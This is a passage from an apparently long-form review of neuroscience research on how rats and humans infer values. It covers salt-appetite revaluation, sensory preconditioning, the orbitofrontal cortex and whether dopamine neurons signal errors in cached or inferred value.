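Dayan and Berridge argue that this assumption already implies a model. To use the salt κ on the salt lever, the brain must have stored what the lever predicts, and it must be able to separate the reward that is about to arrive from whatever comes later. They conclude that at least some Pavlovian values are model-based, whereas theorists had mostly assumed that these values were cached. In their view, κ describes the change in behaviour but not the process that produces it, and they say that nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for that process.

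An ordinary model would not be enough either. The inferred value of the lever is p(salt | lever) × w(salt), where w is what salt is worth to the rat. If the brain gets w by remembering how salt tasted before, w is −10 and the rat should still avoid the lever. The brain has to set w from the body's present state, even though the rat has never tasted salt in that state.

Rats do not always do this when they have to act to obtain salt. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats with a new salt appetite did not favour actions that had earned salt until they had tasted it in that state. In other experiments, however, salt-depleted rats immediately pressed a lever paired with salt more often.

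One explanation is that learned actions rely on a remembered w, which only a new taste can correct. Dayan and Berridge also consider an alternative based on arbitration by uncertainty, which Daw and colleagues proposed. The planner might correctly predict that salt is now good, but with high uncertainty because the state is new, so the old cached value would keep control until the rat had tasted some salt. A Pavlovian prediction doesn't depend on whether an action will work, so it might be less uncertain and take control sooner. Dayan and Berridge leave the question open.

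### Which brain regions are involved

Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after they have been active. While depleted of sodium, some rats had seen the salt lever, some had tasted salt, and some had seen no lever. The rest had normal sodium.

The lever and depletion together raised Fos the most. Fos levels were about 1,700% higher than in normal rats in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum, and more than 450% higher in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. Depletion alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

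Fos in the OFC more than tripled, but the groups were small and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Dayan and Berridge nevertheless list the OFC among the regions where activity rose greatly. The Fos result is weak evidence in the debate about what the OFC does.

The Fos study also describes no group that saw the salt lever while its sodium was normal, so it can't fully separate the effect of the lever from that of the lever combined with sodium depletion. In an earlier experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a main output of the nucleus accumbens, before and after sodium depletion. The rats heard one tone that predicted sugar and another that predicted very salty water. Before depletion, only the sugar tone produced strong firing. After depletion, and before the rats had tasted salt again, the salt tone produced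 at least as much firing as the sugar tone. A rat can't walk up to a tone, so approach movements are unlikely to explain the firing.

The best evidence on the cortex comes from a 1982 experiment by Wirsig and Grill, described by Dayan and Berridge. Rats whose neocortex had been removed still revalued what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite. The neocortex includes the OFC, so this kind of revaluation can happen without the OFC. This is evidence against any theory that all inferred values depend on the OFC, although salt may be a special case, because a need so basic could have its own circuits deeper in the brain.

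### How much of a model does a rat need?

The simplest model Dayan and Berridge consider, stimulus substitution, goes back to Pavlov. In this model, a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory regions as the outcome it predicts. The salt lever would evoke something like the taste of salt. The body's current state would make this evoked taste attractive, as it does the real one, so the rat would not have to plan.

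Both parts of this idea have some support. The worth of the actual taste follows the body's needs. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in rats became less active than usual when the animals tasted salt in the normal state. After sodium depletion, the neurons responded to salt more strongly than they had to sugar. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, found that dopamine release dropped again once depleted rats had received enough sodium, just before their appetitive behaviour faded. Evidence for the evoked taste comes from the lever experiment, in which over 80% of the rats made some of the facial movements of pleasure at the salt lever before any salt arrived.

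But the substitution is never complete. Dayan and Berridge mention hungry rats for which another rat's arrival signalled food. The hungry rats approached and groomed the other rat but did not try to eat it.

Millidge and colleagues think even less may be needed. In their scheme the brain stores several numbers for each cue, one for each basic type of reward, and learns each with its own prediction error. At the time of choice it weights them by present needs:

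value = m(salt) × V(salt) + m(sugar) × V(sugar) + …

Here V(salt) is the amount of salt the rat expects after the cue, with later salt discounted, and m(salt) reflects how far its sodium is below the ideal level. If V(salt) is 10 and m(salt) is −1 in a rat with slightly too much sodium, the lever is worth −10. If depletion raises m(salt) to 1, the lever's value immediately becomes 10. A simulation of this scheme reproduced the switch from avoidance to approach.

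Millidge and colleagues call the scheme purely model-free and conclude that this flexibility doesn't require model-based methods, though they don't deny that the brain may use them too. But V(salt) is an amount of salt rather than an estimate of how good the lever is, so it isn't a cached value in the usual sense. The lever's value exists only once the brain has combined that amount with the present need, which makes it a constructed value. Whether it is also an inferred value depends on whether a stored expectation of salt counts as a model of what leads to what.

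The lever experiment can't settle this, because with one cue and one immediate outcome both methods give the same answer. Their answers would differ if the change affected something the brain had no separate number for. For example, an illness can make a rat avoid one flavour of food while it still eats others, and a single number for "food" could not represent that difference. A stored total would also become out of date if the cue stopped leading to salt.

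A model may also lose detail over time. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training could reduce a rat's expectation of a particular pellet to something like "tasty food". The rat would then keep responding after the pellets had lost their value, so the persistence of overtrained rats need not come from a cached value or a habit. So far this is mainly a new interpretation of old results, and it makes cached and model-based values harder to tell apart.

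It is also unclear how far ahead such a model can predict. In devaluation experiments that Dayan and Berridge cite, cues paired directly with food lost their appeal immediately, but cues learned only through another cue were less affected. Pavlovian revaluation may therefore extend only one step, from a cue to the outcome that directly follows it.

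## A cue that was never rewarded: sensory preconditioning and the orbitofrontal cortex

The salt lever had a cached value when the test began, but that value was out of date. Another way to separate inference from storage is to test an animal with a cue that has no cached value of its own. This method is called sensory preconditioning and dates back to a 1939 paper by W. J. Brogden. Most of the experiments using it to study the OFC come from Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse or from its collaborators.

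The procedure has three phases. First, a rat hears two pairs of ten-second sounds, without any food. Cue A (say, a clicker) comes just before cue B (a steady tone), and cue C (white noise) comes just before cue D (a siren). After about 12 presentations of each pair over two days, the experimenter plays B and D alone, and gives sugar pellets with B but not D. Finally, in a probe test, the rat hears A and C alone, and the experimenter measures how much of the time its head is in the food cup.

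Rats spend more time in the cup during A than during C. The comparison with C matters because a hungry rat might check the cup at any sound in a box where it has eaten. The rat has heard A and C equally often, and each came before a sound that meant nothing at the time. The only difference is that the sound that followed A was later paired with food, and the sound that followed C was not.

Temporal-difference learning can't explain the preference for A. As in latent learning, nothing in the first phase has any value, so A's value stays at 0. B's value then climbs towards 10, but the rat doesn't hear A again until the test, so A starts the test at 0, just like C.

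The order of the phases is crucial. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe, 2021) describes the reverse order, second-order conditioning, in which the rat learns that B brings food before it hears A followed by B. If B is already worth 8.9, the first pairing raises A's value to about 1.8 (with a learning rate of 0.2 and γ at 1). A then has a cached value, although food never followed it directly.

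In sensory preconditioning, the rat has to combine two things it learned on different days, that A leads to B and that B leads to food. According to *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, responding to A grows over the first several pairings of A with B and then declines, and the researchers saw this themselves when they gave rats 48 pairings instead of 12. This is hard to explain with any simple account in which a stronger link from A to B makes the rat respond more.

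### Silencing the OFC at the test

Jones and colleagues used this task to test two views of the OFC. If the OFC signals economic value wherever that value comes from, silencing it should disrupt responding to both A and B. If rats need the OFC only to infer a value, silencing it should disrupt responding only to A, because rats can still use the cached value of B.

The experiment had 16 rats in each group. The rats went through the first two phases with a working OFC, which the experimenters then silenced with drugs for the probe test. Silencing it abolished the extra responding to A but left responding to B unchanged. The rats evidently still wanted food, knew where it came from and remembered what B meant.

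The result is strong evidence that the OFC matters for inference in this task, but it has the weakness that Bell and Bultitude described. Responding to A takes two remembered links and responding to B takes only one, so A may simply be the harder cue. Normal responding to B also shows only that rats can respond to it without the OFC, which doesn't establish that intact rats rely on its cached value.

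A companion experiment looked at learning, which depends on surprise in the Rescorla-Wagner model. If a light comes on together with A and food follows, a rat that can infer food from A already expects the food, so it should learn little about the light. A rat that can't make the inference will be surprised and should learn more. Jones and colleagues found that rats needed the OFC for learning when they had to infer the value, but not when a cached value was enough. They concluded that the OFC gives access to a model of the world from which the brain can compute value, rather than signalling value as such.

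### Learning about sounds that mean nothing yet

If the OFC handled only value, its neurons should not respond to the sounds in the first phase, when none of them is worth anything. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues (2018), in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*, recorded from the OFC of 21 rats. Of the 266 neurons recorded over the two days of pairings, 112 fired more during at least one sound. Of these, 45 responded to both sounds of a pair, and only 23 to sounds from different pairs. Across all the neurons, the strengths of the responses to A and B were closely correlated (0.74), whereas those to B and C were barely correlated (0.16).

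At least part of this similarity seems to come from learning, although slow drift in the neurons' firing is a simpler explanation for some of it. Drift would make A and B look alike because the experimenters played the sounds of a pair one straight after the other, and the two pairs in separate blocks. But the similarity became more consistent from the first day to the second. A computer program that identified the sounds from the neurons' firing also mistook A for B, or C for D, more often on the second day, even after the researchers corrected for differences in background firing.

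The link to the rats' later behaviour is less certain. In the probe test, 14 of the 21 rats responded more to A than to C. In those rats, the neurons still responded similarly to cues that had been paired. In the other seven they did not, though only 55 neurons came from those seven. Reviewers pointed out that the preference for A was weak, perhaps no larger than in the rats whose OFC Jones and colleagues had silenced. They also objected that the analysis pooled neurons from different animals. Sadacca and colleagues replied that recording cables tend to reduce responding. They confirmed the result for the first phase by comparing individual recordings, but had too few neurons per rat to do the same for the probe test.

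In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, Hart, Sharpe and colleagues tested whether rats need this activity by silencing the OFC during the first phase only. They gave 21 rats a protein that silences neurons when exposed to light, and shone light into the OFC from half a second before each pair of sounds until the pair ended. Another 22 rats received the light without the protein. The OFC worked normally in both groups for the rest of the experiment.

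Both groups learned equally well that B brought food. In the probe test, the control rats responded more to A than to C, but the rats with a silenced OFC did not. The effects were modest (p = 0.046 for the controls' preference and p = 0.04 for the difference between the groups), even with more than 20 rats in each group.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the OFC contributes only value. The rats had no values to represent while the OFC was silenced, yet they later failed to make the inference. The finding fits better with the experiment by Costa and colleagues, in which silencing the OFC during learning left rats unable to adjust selectively to devaluation. The OFC seems to help rats learn the probabilities in the formula for inferred value, as well as use what they have learned.

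Hart and colleagues consider several other explanations. The rats might have confused A with C, but then they should probably have responded to both sounds more than they did. Silencing might have distracted them, but their later learning about B was normal. It is harder to rule out that the OFC supports attention without storing the link between the sounds. All the rats had learned to collect pellets from the cup before the first phase, which may have made them more attentive to anything in the box. The researchers consider this explanation less likely, but the experiment doesn't exclude it. They also didn't silence the OFC between trials, so the result can't show that its activity matters only while the sounds are playing.

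Regions other than the OFC are also involved. Hart and colleagues cite evidence that interfering with the hippocampus, the retrosplenial cortex or the perirhinal cortex, which all have a role in memory, impairs this kind of learning. Pinho, Ramon-Duaso and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsal hippocampus mediates light-tone associations in male mice*, add evidence for the hippocampus in a second species.

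### The same test in people

In *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, Wang, Schoenbaum and Kahnt (2020) scanned people's brains during a version of the task with abstract symbols. They analysed data from 24 participants, who learned eight A–B pairs and eight C–D pairs. Each B symbol then brought a dollar and each D symbol brought nothing. In the probe test, participants predicted a reward more often for A than for C, although they answered more slowly for A and C than for B and D. Those who remembered the pairs better also made better inferences (a correlation of 0.68).

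During the first phase, the activity patterns evoked by the two symbols of a pair became more alike in both the hippocampus and the OFC. Wang and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish B from D using the activity they had evoked in the second phase, and tested it on the activity that A and C evoked in the probe test. The program could distinguish A from C using activity in the OFC but not in the hippocampus.

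That could mean that A brought to mind either B or the dollar. To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained the program on seven sets of symbols and tested it on the eighth. It still succeeded in the inner part of the OFC, which suggests that this area represented the expected money. The hippocampus may help supply the links, since its activity was more closely coupled with the OFC's when people judged A and C than when they judged B and D. People whose coupling increased more also tended to answer faster.

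In *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, the team then used magnetic stimulation to test whether people need the OFC for such inferences. The rewards were food smells, and the participants arrived hungry. After they learned which symbols brought a smell, 24 of them received 40 seconds of pulses meant to disrupt the OFC, and 23 received much weaker pulses as a sham. Everyone then predicted what would follow each symbol.

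The stimulated group predicted a smell less often for A than the sham group did (p = 0.020). The groups didn't differ significantly for B, and the effect on A was significantly larger than the effect on B. Stimulation didn't significantly worsen memory for the pairs, so the participants may have kept both links and had trouble combining them. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the study couldn't rule out a small effect on memory.

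The agreement with the rat results is impressive, but the method is much less direct. Like Liu and colleagues, the researchers reached the OFC only indirectly, here through a spot on the right side of the frontal lobe. They didn't scan the participants afterwards to check which regions the pulses had affected. Real stimulation also causes more twitching and discomfort than the sham. Discomfort alone seems unlikely to explain trouble with A but not B, although it might interfere more with the harder question. Stimulation also reduced correct inferences without eliminating them, perhaps because the opposite side of the brain compensated or because people had another way to answer.

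### Did A gain its value earlier?

So far we have assumed that A has no value until the test. But once a rat has heard A and B together, B may remind it of A. If so, the rat thinks of A each time food follows B, and its brain might link both sounds to the reward. Psychologists call this mediated learning.

Suppose being reminded of A has 30% of the effect of hearing it. A's cached value then rises 30% as fast as B's, reaching about 2.7 when B's reaches 8.9. At the test, the rat would respond to A simply by reading out this stored value. Rehearsing the sounds after training could have the same result.

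In *The expanding role of dopamine*, a commentary on recordings from dopamine neurons in the same task, Doll and Daw (2016) propose explanations along these lines. They argue that some of an animal's more sophisticated predictions may build on ordinary dopamine-based learning. Shohamy and Daw (2015) suggest more generally that the brain may combine separate memories when a decision comes up, or combine them in advance into a network of related experiences.

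Either way, the rat must first learn that A goes with B, so mediated learning isn't purely model-free, even though it ends in a cached value. The experiment by Hart and colleagues therefore can't distinguish mediated learning from inference at the test, because silencing the OFC while the rats learned the pairs would prevent both.

There is good evidence that value can spread this way in people. Wimmer and Shohamy (2012) scanned participants who had already learned associations between items and then received money for some of them. The rewards reactivated memories of the associated items, and participants later tended to choose those items even though they had never earned money from them. Hippocampal activity and the reactivation of these memories predicted this bias.

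Wang and colleagues looked for the same process and did not find it. If B had called A to mind while B was being paired with money, the activity for B should have looked more like it did at the end of the first phase, when people knew the pairs, than at the beginning, but it didn't in either the OFC or the hippocampus. At the test, however, OFC activity for A and C did look more like it had at the end of the first phase, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that A now evoked B. The evidence is indirect, since other changes during learning could make the patterns similar, and a scanner might easily miss a weak or brief memory of A.

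The studies may disagree because their tasks differed. The team that ran the stimulation study notes that earlier evidence for mediated learning came from experiments with meaningful pictures, such as faces, body parts and scenes. Abstract symbols are harder to remember and may come to mind less readily. The team also told its participants to learn the pairs and use them in the test, which encourages deliberate inference. Rats receive no instructions, so the human results can't settle which process rats use.

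One argument against mediated learning in rats comes from Jones and colleagues' original result. If A had a cached value like B's, silencing the OFC at the test should have spared responding to both. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the OFC is unnecessary for cached values, so it can't also serve as independent proof of that. A small cached value might also be easier to disrupt than a large one. It would be better to have evidence about A's value that doesn't depend on the OFC.

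### Devaluing the food, and working for the cue

Hart and colleagues tested 13 of their control rats after using an injection that causes illness to put some of them off the food pellets. The others received the injection a day after eating the pellets, so that they wouldn't blame the food. The rats then heard A six times without food. In the first two trials, those that had learned to avoid the pellets responded less to A than the comparison group did (p = 0.02).

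A cached value would not have fallen, because the rats hadn't heard A since the food became unpleasant. The drop in responding is therefore good evidence that the rats used a model. Hart and colleagues add that if A had gained value through mediated learning, some responding should have survived devaluation, and they saw no sign of this. That is much weaker evidence against a cached value, because with 13 rats in two groups, and responding that faded within a few trials in both, the experiment could easily have missed a small cached value alongside the inferred one.

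Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) had already argued in *Preconditioned cues have no value* that devaluation couldn't settle the matter, and used a different test. Rats will press a lever just to hear a sound that has come before food. They do this even after the food has been devalued, so a cached value is normally enough to make a sound rewarding in itself. If mediated learning gives A a cached value, rats should work to hear A.

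In the first experiment, 22 rats could press one lever to hear two seconds of A or another to hear two seconds of C. They rarely pressed either lever and showed no preference between them. When the levers played B and D instead, they pressed more for B than for D. When the researchers later played the sounds without levers, the same rats went to the food cup more for A than for C, so they had learned the connection.

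In a second experiment, the researchers gave other rats the same training in the opposite order, pairing B with food before the rats heard A followed by B. These rats did press for A. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because A was equally remote from food in both experiments, so distance from the reward can't explain the difference. Rats pressed for A only when B already had value before A was paired with it, as the temporal-difference rule predicts.

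Sharpe and colleagues therefore have a strong case that A had no cached value in their procedure, though they don't claim to have ruled out mediated learning. When B reminds a rat of A, the rat might learn that A leads to food without storing how good A is. At the test it would go straight from A to food, without thinking of B, and use the food's current worth to value A. Such a rat would respond less to A after the food was devalued, and might not work to hear A. It might also need the OFC to respond to A but not to B, since only B would also have a cached value. The rat would still infer A's value at the test, but it would have linked A to food beforehand.

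The lever result is also a problem for the standard account. Sharpe and colleagues cite evidence that animals will work for a cue that has only a model-based value. If A gave the rats access to the current value of food through B, they should have pressed at least a little more for A than for C. The researchers suggest that A may not bring any value to mind automatically, perhaps because it never came directly before anything valuable at the time.

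A rat might then go to the cup when it hears A because it expects pellets there, without finding A attractive. The human tasks leave the same possibility open, since participants only had to predict which outcome would follow. Sensory preconditioning clearly shows that rats and people can infer an outcome they have never experienced after a cue, but it is less clear that they also compute a value for the cue.

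## Do dopamine neurons know inferred values?

Dopamine neurons offer another way to find out whether a rat works out a value for cue A, because the leading theory of what they do is about value.

### The reward prediction error theory

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal δ, the error in temporal-difference learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) write in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the original monkey recordings fitted the proposal.

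Suppose a tone has come before a pellet worth 10 so often that the tone's cached value is 10 (with γ = 1). When the tone starts without warning, δ is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, and the neurons fire a burst. When the pellet arrives on time, δ is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and their firing doesn't change. If the pellet fails to arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, and they fire less than usual.

Later experiments showed that such bursts can cause learning. Rats normally fail to learn about a new cue when another cue already predicts the food, an effect called blocking. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the food came, and the rats learned about the new cue.

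Temporal-difference theory is still gaining support. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) trained mice with an odour followed by a light pulse that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, in place of a reward. The odour gradually came to trigger dopamine by itself, and dopamine dipped when the pulse did not come, though both effects were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. Some accumbens neurons also began to respond to the odour, as they would if they stored its value. When the researchers stimulated neurons of this type directly in untrained mice, dopamine release roughly followed the change in the neurons' activity rather than its level, which is the subtraction that temporal-difference learning needs.

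In this theory, the brain learns values from dopamine signals, and those values supply the expectations behind the next dopamine signal. Doll and Daw describe this as a closed loop. The loop should contain only reward predictions learned through direct pairing. In sensory preconditioning, A's cached value is 0, so δ should be 0 when A starts, just as it is for the control cue C. If dopamine neurons respond more to A than to C, they must receive information from outside the loop.

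### Recording dopamine neurons during the test

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) looked for such a response with electrodes in the ventral tegmental area of 14 rats. Electrodes don't show which cells release dopamine, so the researchers sorted neurons by their responses to B and its reward, flavoured milk, using a method that had identified dopamine neurons almost perfectly in earlier work.

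Of the 102 neurons recorded in the probe test, 52 fired in the brief bursts typical of dopamine neurons. These fired more to B than to D, as the theory predicts, but they also fired more to A than to C. Neurons that distinguished B from D more strongly also tended to distinguish A from C more strongly (a correlation of 0.63). The neurons fired somewhat to C as well, perhaps because the rats hadn't heard it for days, but the rats hadn't heard A for days either, so novelty can't explain why the neurons fired more to A.

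Sadacca and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons draw on inferred and cached values in the same way. They thought one error signal with access to many kinds of information was a simpler explanation than two separate signals. Part of the response to B may also rest on inference, since animals normally respond less to a cue like B once the food it predicts has lost its value.

The comparison of A with C is well designed, but the statistics treat the 52 neurons as independent although they came from only 14 rats. A could also have gained a stored value earlier, through mediated learning. Sadacca and colleagues tried to make this unlikely by always playing A before B, since a sound is a poor reminder of what came before it, and by giving the rats three times as many pairings of B with milk as of A with B.

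Experiments that change the value of a reward have produced mixed results. Sadacca and colleagues mention one report that a cue triggered less dopamine release after its reward had lost value, and another that dopamine release in response to a salt cue did not change immediately when rats became sodium-deficient.

### Adding and removing dopamine

Even if inferred values contribute to the dopamine signal, the brain might still use the signal to learn only cached values. To find out, experimenters have to change the signal and see what the animal learns.

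In 2017, Schoenbaum's laboratory used a version of blocking that involved no food at first. Rats learned that a light led to a tone. The experimenters then presented the light together with a new sound, such as a clicker, again followed by the tone. Since the light already predicted the tone, rats would normally learn little about the clicker. In 18 rats, however, the experimenters triggered a burst of dopamine firing as the tone began. They later paired the tone with food.

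When these rats heard the clicker alone, they went to the food cup more often than when they heard a siren. The siren had the same history, except that the dopamine burst had come two or three minutes after the tone ended. The 19 control rats showed no such difference. Devaluing the pellets reduced the stimulated rats' response to the clicker, so the burst had not simply given it a fixed value. In a second experiment, the team suppressed dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the change from one neutral sound to the next. The rats then responded less to the first sound, as if they had not fully learned the link.

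*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three further experiments, which also tested whether rats would press a lever to hear or see the cue. The first repeated the blocking procedure with eight stimulated rats and eight controls. The stimulated rats again went to the food cup more for the clicker than for the siren, but they didn't press the lever more to hear it. They did press the lever to hear the tone, which had come directly before food.

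In the second experiment, the burst came at the start of B in ordinary A–B pairings. The rats should later respond more to A if the burst added value to it, but less if the burst strengthened the link between A and B, because too many pairings are known to weaken this kind of inference. The 14 stimulated rats did not respond more to A than to C, while the 14 controls did. This is evidence against the burst adding value, but it could have had the same effect by disrupting learning.

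The third experiment makes disruption a less likely explanation. Rats learned that one sound brought food and another did not, but that the reverse was true if a light came first. Six rats received dopamine bursts at the start of each sound that followed the light, and they learned the rule faster than six controls. After 280 of these trials, they still pressed no more for the light than the controls did.

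The groups were small, so the lever tests could have missed a modest gain in value. Dopamine can also create value in other circumstances. The stimulated rats from the first experiment pressed a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons, and in other studies animals worked for a cue after it had been paired directly with such stimulation many times. The researchers suggest that brief bursts timed to an outside event teach links between events, whereas longer or less precisely timed release can create a drive to seek something.

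None of this shows that dopamine normally signals errors about neutral sounds. It might only need to be present for such learning to occur, or it might increase attention. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers had to measure dopamine while rats learned the pairs.

### Dopamine while rats learn neutral pairs

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of 14 male rats, using a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. Eight of the rats had an engineered receptor in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) that silences neurons when a particular drug is present. All 14 received the drug before the final test so that any side effects would be the same in both groups.

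In the first phase the rats heard each pair of sounds 12 times. At first every sound produced a similar peak of dopamine. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled novelty. But the peaks for B and D, the sounds the rats could predict, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The pattern was the same in the dorsomedial striatum, though weaker and slower to develop.

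An error in predicting events, regardless of their value, would behave this way. Let p be how strongly the rat expects B after A, and suppose p starts at 0 and each pairing closes a fifth of the gap between p and 1. After 12 pairings p is 0.93, so B produces an error of only 0.07. A remains a surprise because nothing predicts it.

Costa and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. One was that the rats might just have grown used to B and D. To check this, the researchers trained five other rats in the same way and then reversed the order of the sounds within each pair. On the last trial before the reversal, B and D triggered almost no dopamine release. On the next trial, when they came first, they triggered dopamine peaks again. The peaks for A and C became slightly smaller now that another sound came before them.

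The other possibility was that any second sound releases little dopamine because the rat expects something to follow the first. In six more rats, the researchers swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Every sound was still familiar and in its usual position, but dopamine release to B and D increased.

This increase built up over about three seconds instead of peaking within one, perhaps because the rats needed time to recognize that the sound was not the one they expected. The researchers apparently chose their time window to fit this slow response, and the increase for B and D was barely significant (p = 0.047). The swap is the more informative control because it shows that dopamine depends on which sound the rat expected, but its result is less certain.

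When B began to bring pellets in the second phase, dopamine in the accumbens gradually responded less to the pellets and more to B, as the classical theory predicts. The same change was weaker in the dorsomedial striatum.

In the final test, silencing the OFC eliminated the rats' preference for A over C but left their preference for B over D intact, as in earlier experiments. In the control rats, A and C triggered similar dopamine release in the accumbens (p = 0.33), which conflicts with the 2016 recordings, although the rats went to the food cup more for A. When the OFC was silenced, the peak for A was smaller than in the control rats (p = 0.043) and smaller than the peak for C (p = 0.044). The peaks for the other three sounds did not differ significantly between the groups, and the dorsomedial striatum showed no difference for any sound.

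In Costa and colleagues' experiment, the accumbens dopamine response to A evidently depended on the OFC in a way that the response to C did not. They conclude that this dopamine reflects inferred value with the help of the OFC, but the experiment doesn't establish that the OFC's contribution is a value. Suppose a sound the rat hasn't heard for days produces a response of 5, and inferred value adds 3 to the response to A. Control rats should then show 8 for A and 5 for C, and silencing the OFC should reduce A to 5. The actual results were more like 5 for both sounds with the OFC working, and 3 for A and 5 for C with it silenced.

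The researchers offer several explanations for the mismatch. Dopamine release may not closely follow the firing of dopamine neurons, and the neurons recorded in 2016 may have sent their signals elsewhere. The control rats might also have treated A and C alike because both had first appeared without food. Or the groups may have been too small to show the true pattern. The researchers started with 24 rats, but three lost their implants and seven were excluded for not responding at least twice as much to B as to D. The exclusion was reasonable, since a rat that hasn't learned about B has no basis for an inference about A, but it left only six controls.

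### A general error, or an error about reward?

Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) propose that dopamine neurons signal violated expectations in general, and that the brain uses these signals to learn how events are connected. Costa and colleagues favour a similar view. Such a view explains why dopamine's response to a neutral sound depends on how well the rat predicted it, and why artificial dopamine bursts can strengthen the links between such sounds.

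Another test is to change the kind of reward without changing its value. A pure value error would then be zero, but *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* describes earlier findings in rats and people that dopamine neurons respond to such changes. A separate reward error for each type of reward, as in the scheme of Millidge and colleagues, could explain this response, but not errors about sounds that have nothing to do with reward.

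The general view has to explain how the rest of the brain could learn which expectation was wrong, since a single burst can't carry that information. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that groups of dopamine neurons carry it together. The view is also hard to refute, because Costa and colleagues don't require dopamine to fall when an expected sound doesn't come.

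A more conservative view keeps the reward error but lets a model of the world supply some of the values in it. When the rat heard A, it would infer a value from A's link to B, and that value would enter δ in the usual way. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) had already described the signal as compatible with both model-free and model-based learning. The circuit that Campbell and colleagues describe also fits this view, because its subtraction would work equally well on cached and inferred values.

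If this is right, inferred values could be cached. Suppose a rat infers that A is worth 9, and then a new light comes on before A. When A starts, δ is 9, so the light gains a cached value even though the rat has never received food after either cue. Something similar could happen without new experience if the brain replays old events and learns from them with the ordinary error rule. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes replay as promising but unlikely to explain all flexible behaviour by itself.

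This view explains the 2016 recordings well, but not the first phase of the 2025 experiment. No reward had followed any of the sounds, so a model would have given them all a value of 0. A defender could reply that new sounds are valuable in themselves, or that the rats had come to expect food from any sound in the box. Costa and colleagues point out that rats don't work to hear sounds trained in this way, and that responses to A and C shrank when they should have grown. A novelty bonus also wouldn't explain why familiar sounds triggered more dopamine release after the swap, unless the bonus depended on which sound the rat expected, which would make it very close to a general prediction error.

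### Gershman's account

Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, keeps the reward error too, but changes what the brain stores. In this theory the brain keeps an estimate of each cue's value, how uncertain that estimate is (its variance), and how closely the values of different cues go together (their covariance). When A leads to B without reward, the rat doesn't learn that either sound is good, but it does learn that they are probably worth about the same. If B later brings food, the value of A should therefore rise too:

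change in B's value = variance of B × δ / λ

change in A's value = covariance of A and B × δ / λ

Here λ is the total uncertainty about the coming reward. This simple example uses Gershman's starting variances of 1 for each cue and 1 for the reward, and ignores discounting, gradual changes in the world and the silence around each pair. After 12 pairings, the variance of B is 0.52 and its covariance with A is 0.48. The first pellet after B, worth 10, produces a δ of 10, and λ is 1.52. B's value rises from 0 to about 3.4 and A's from 0 to about 3.2, although the rat doesn't hear A on that trial.

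By the time of the test, A has a stored value, so dopamine neurons can respond to it without any new inference. But the brain used what it knew about the relation between A and B to store that value. The theory also explains why animals learn more slowly about a cue they have often met without reward, and why dopamine responses barely increase with reward size when different cues predict rewards of very different sizes.

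Gershman suggests that the OFC transforms information about the cues so that an ordinary error rule can make these linked updates. If so, OFC neurons that respond to one sound of a pair should tend to respond to the other, as Sadacca, Wied and colleagues found in 2018. In a simulation without the OFC, the response to A disappeared and the response to B survived, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But they silenced the OFC only at the test, when, on this theory, A should already have had a stored value like B's, so their result counts against the theory just as it does against mediated learning.

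The lever tests are another problem for the theory, since rats should work to hear A if it has a stored value, and they don't. Devaluation is less decisive, because the theory could treat the taste of the pellets as another cue whose value is linked to those of A and B. The first phase of the 2025 experiment is harder to explain, because every expected reward was 0 and no reward came, so δ should have been 0 for every sound. The theory would also need a lot of memory, since a brain tracking 1,000 cues would have to store about half a million variances and covariances.

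Different dopamine neurons may also carry different prediction errors. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions vary in their activity and in the genes they express, and *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports signals in the tail of the striatum about an animal's own movements. Costa and colleagues found errors about both neutral sounds and food at the same sites, but their method adds up the dopamine released by many nerve endings, so it can't show whether the same neurons produced both.

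## Choosing between familiar foods: is value recomputed every time?

When a food has just lost its worth, or a cue has never come before food, an animal has to infer the value because the stored one is out of date or missing. Most choices don't require this inference. A monkey that has drunk the same two juices for months could look up a stored value for each, and would usually make the same choices as a monkey that worked the values out. Even so, neuroeconomists, who combine economics with brain research, have tended to assume that the brain computes the values afresh each time.

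### Measuring a preference in drops of water

Their standard experiment is the economic choice task, in which an animal chooses between two foods or drinks offered in varying amounts. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues used sugar water and plain water. On each trial, a mouse smelled one odour from the left and another from the right. Each odour stood for one of the drinks, and its strength indicated the number of drops. The mouse then licked one of two spouts to get the drink on that side.

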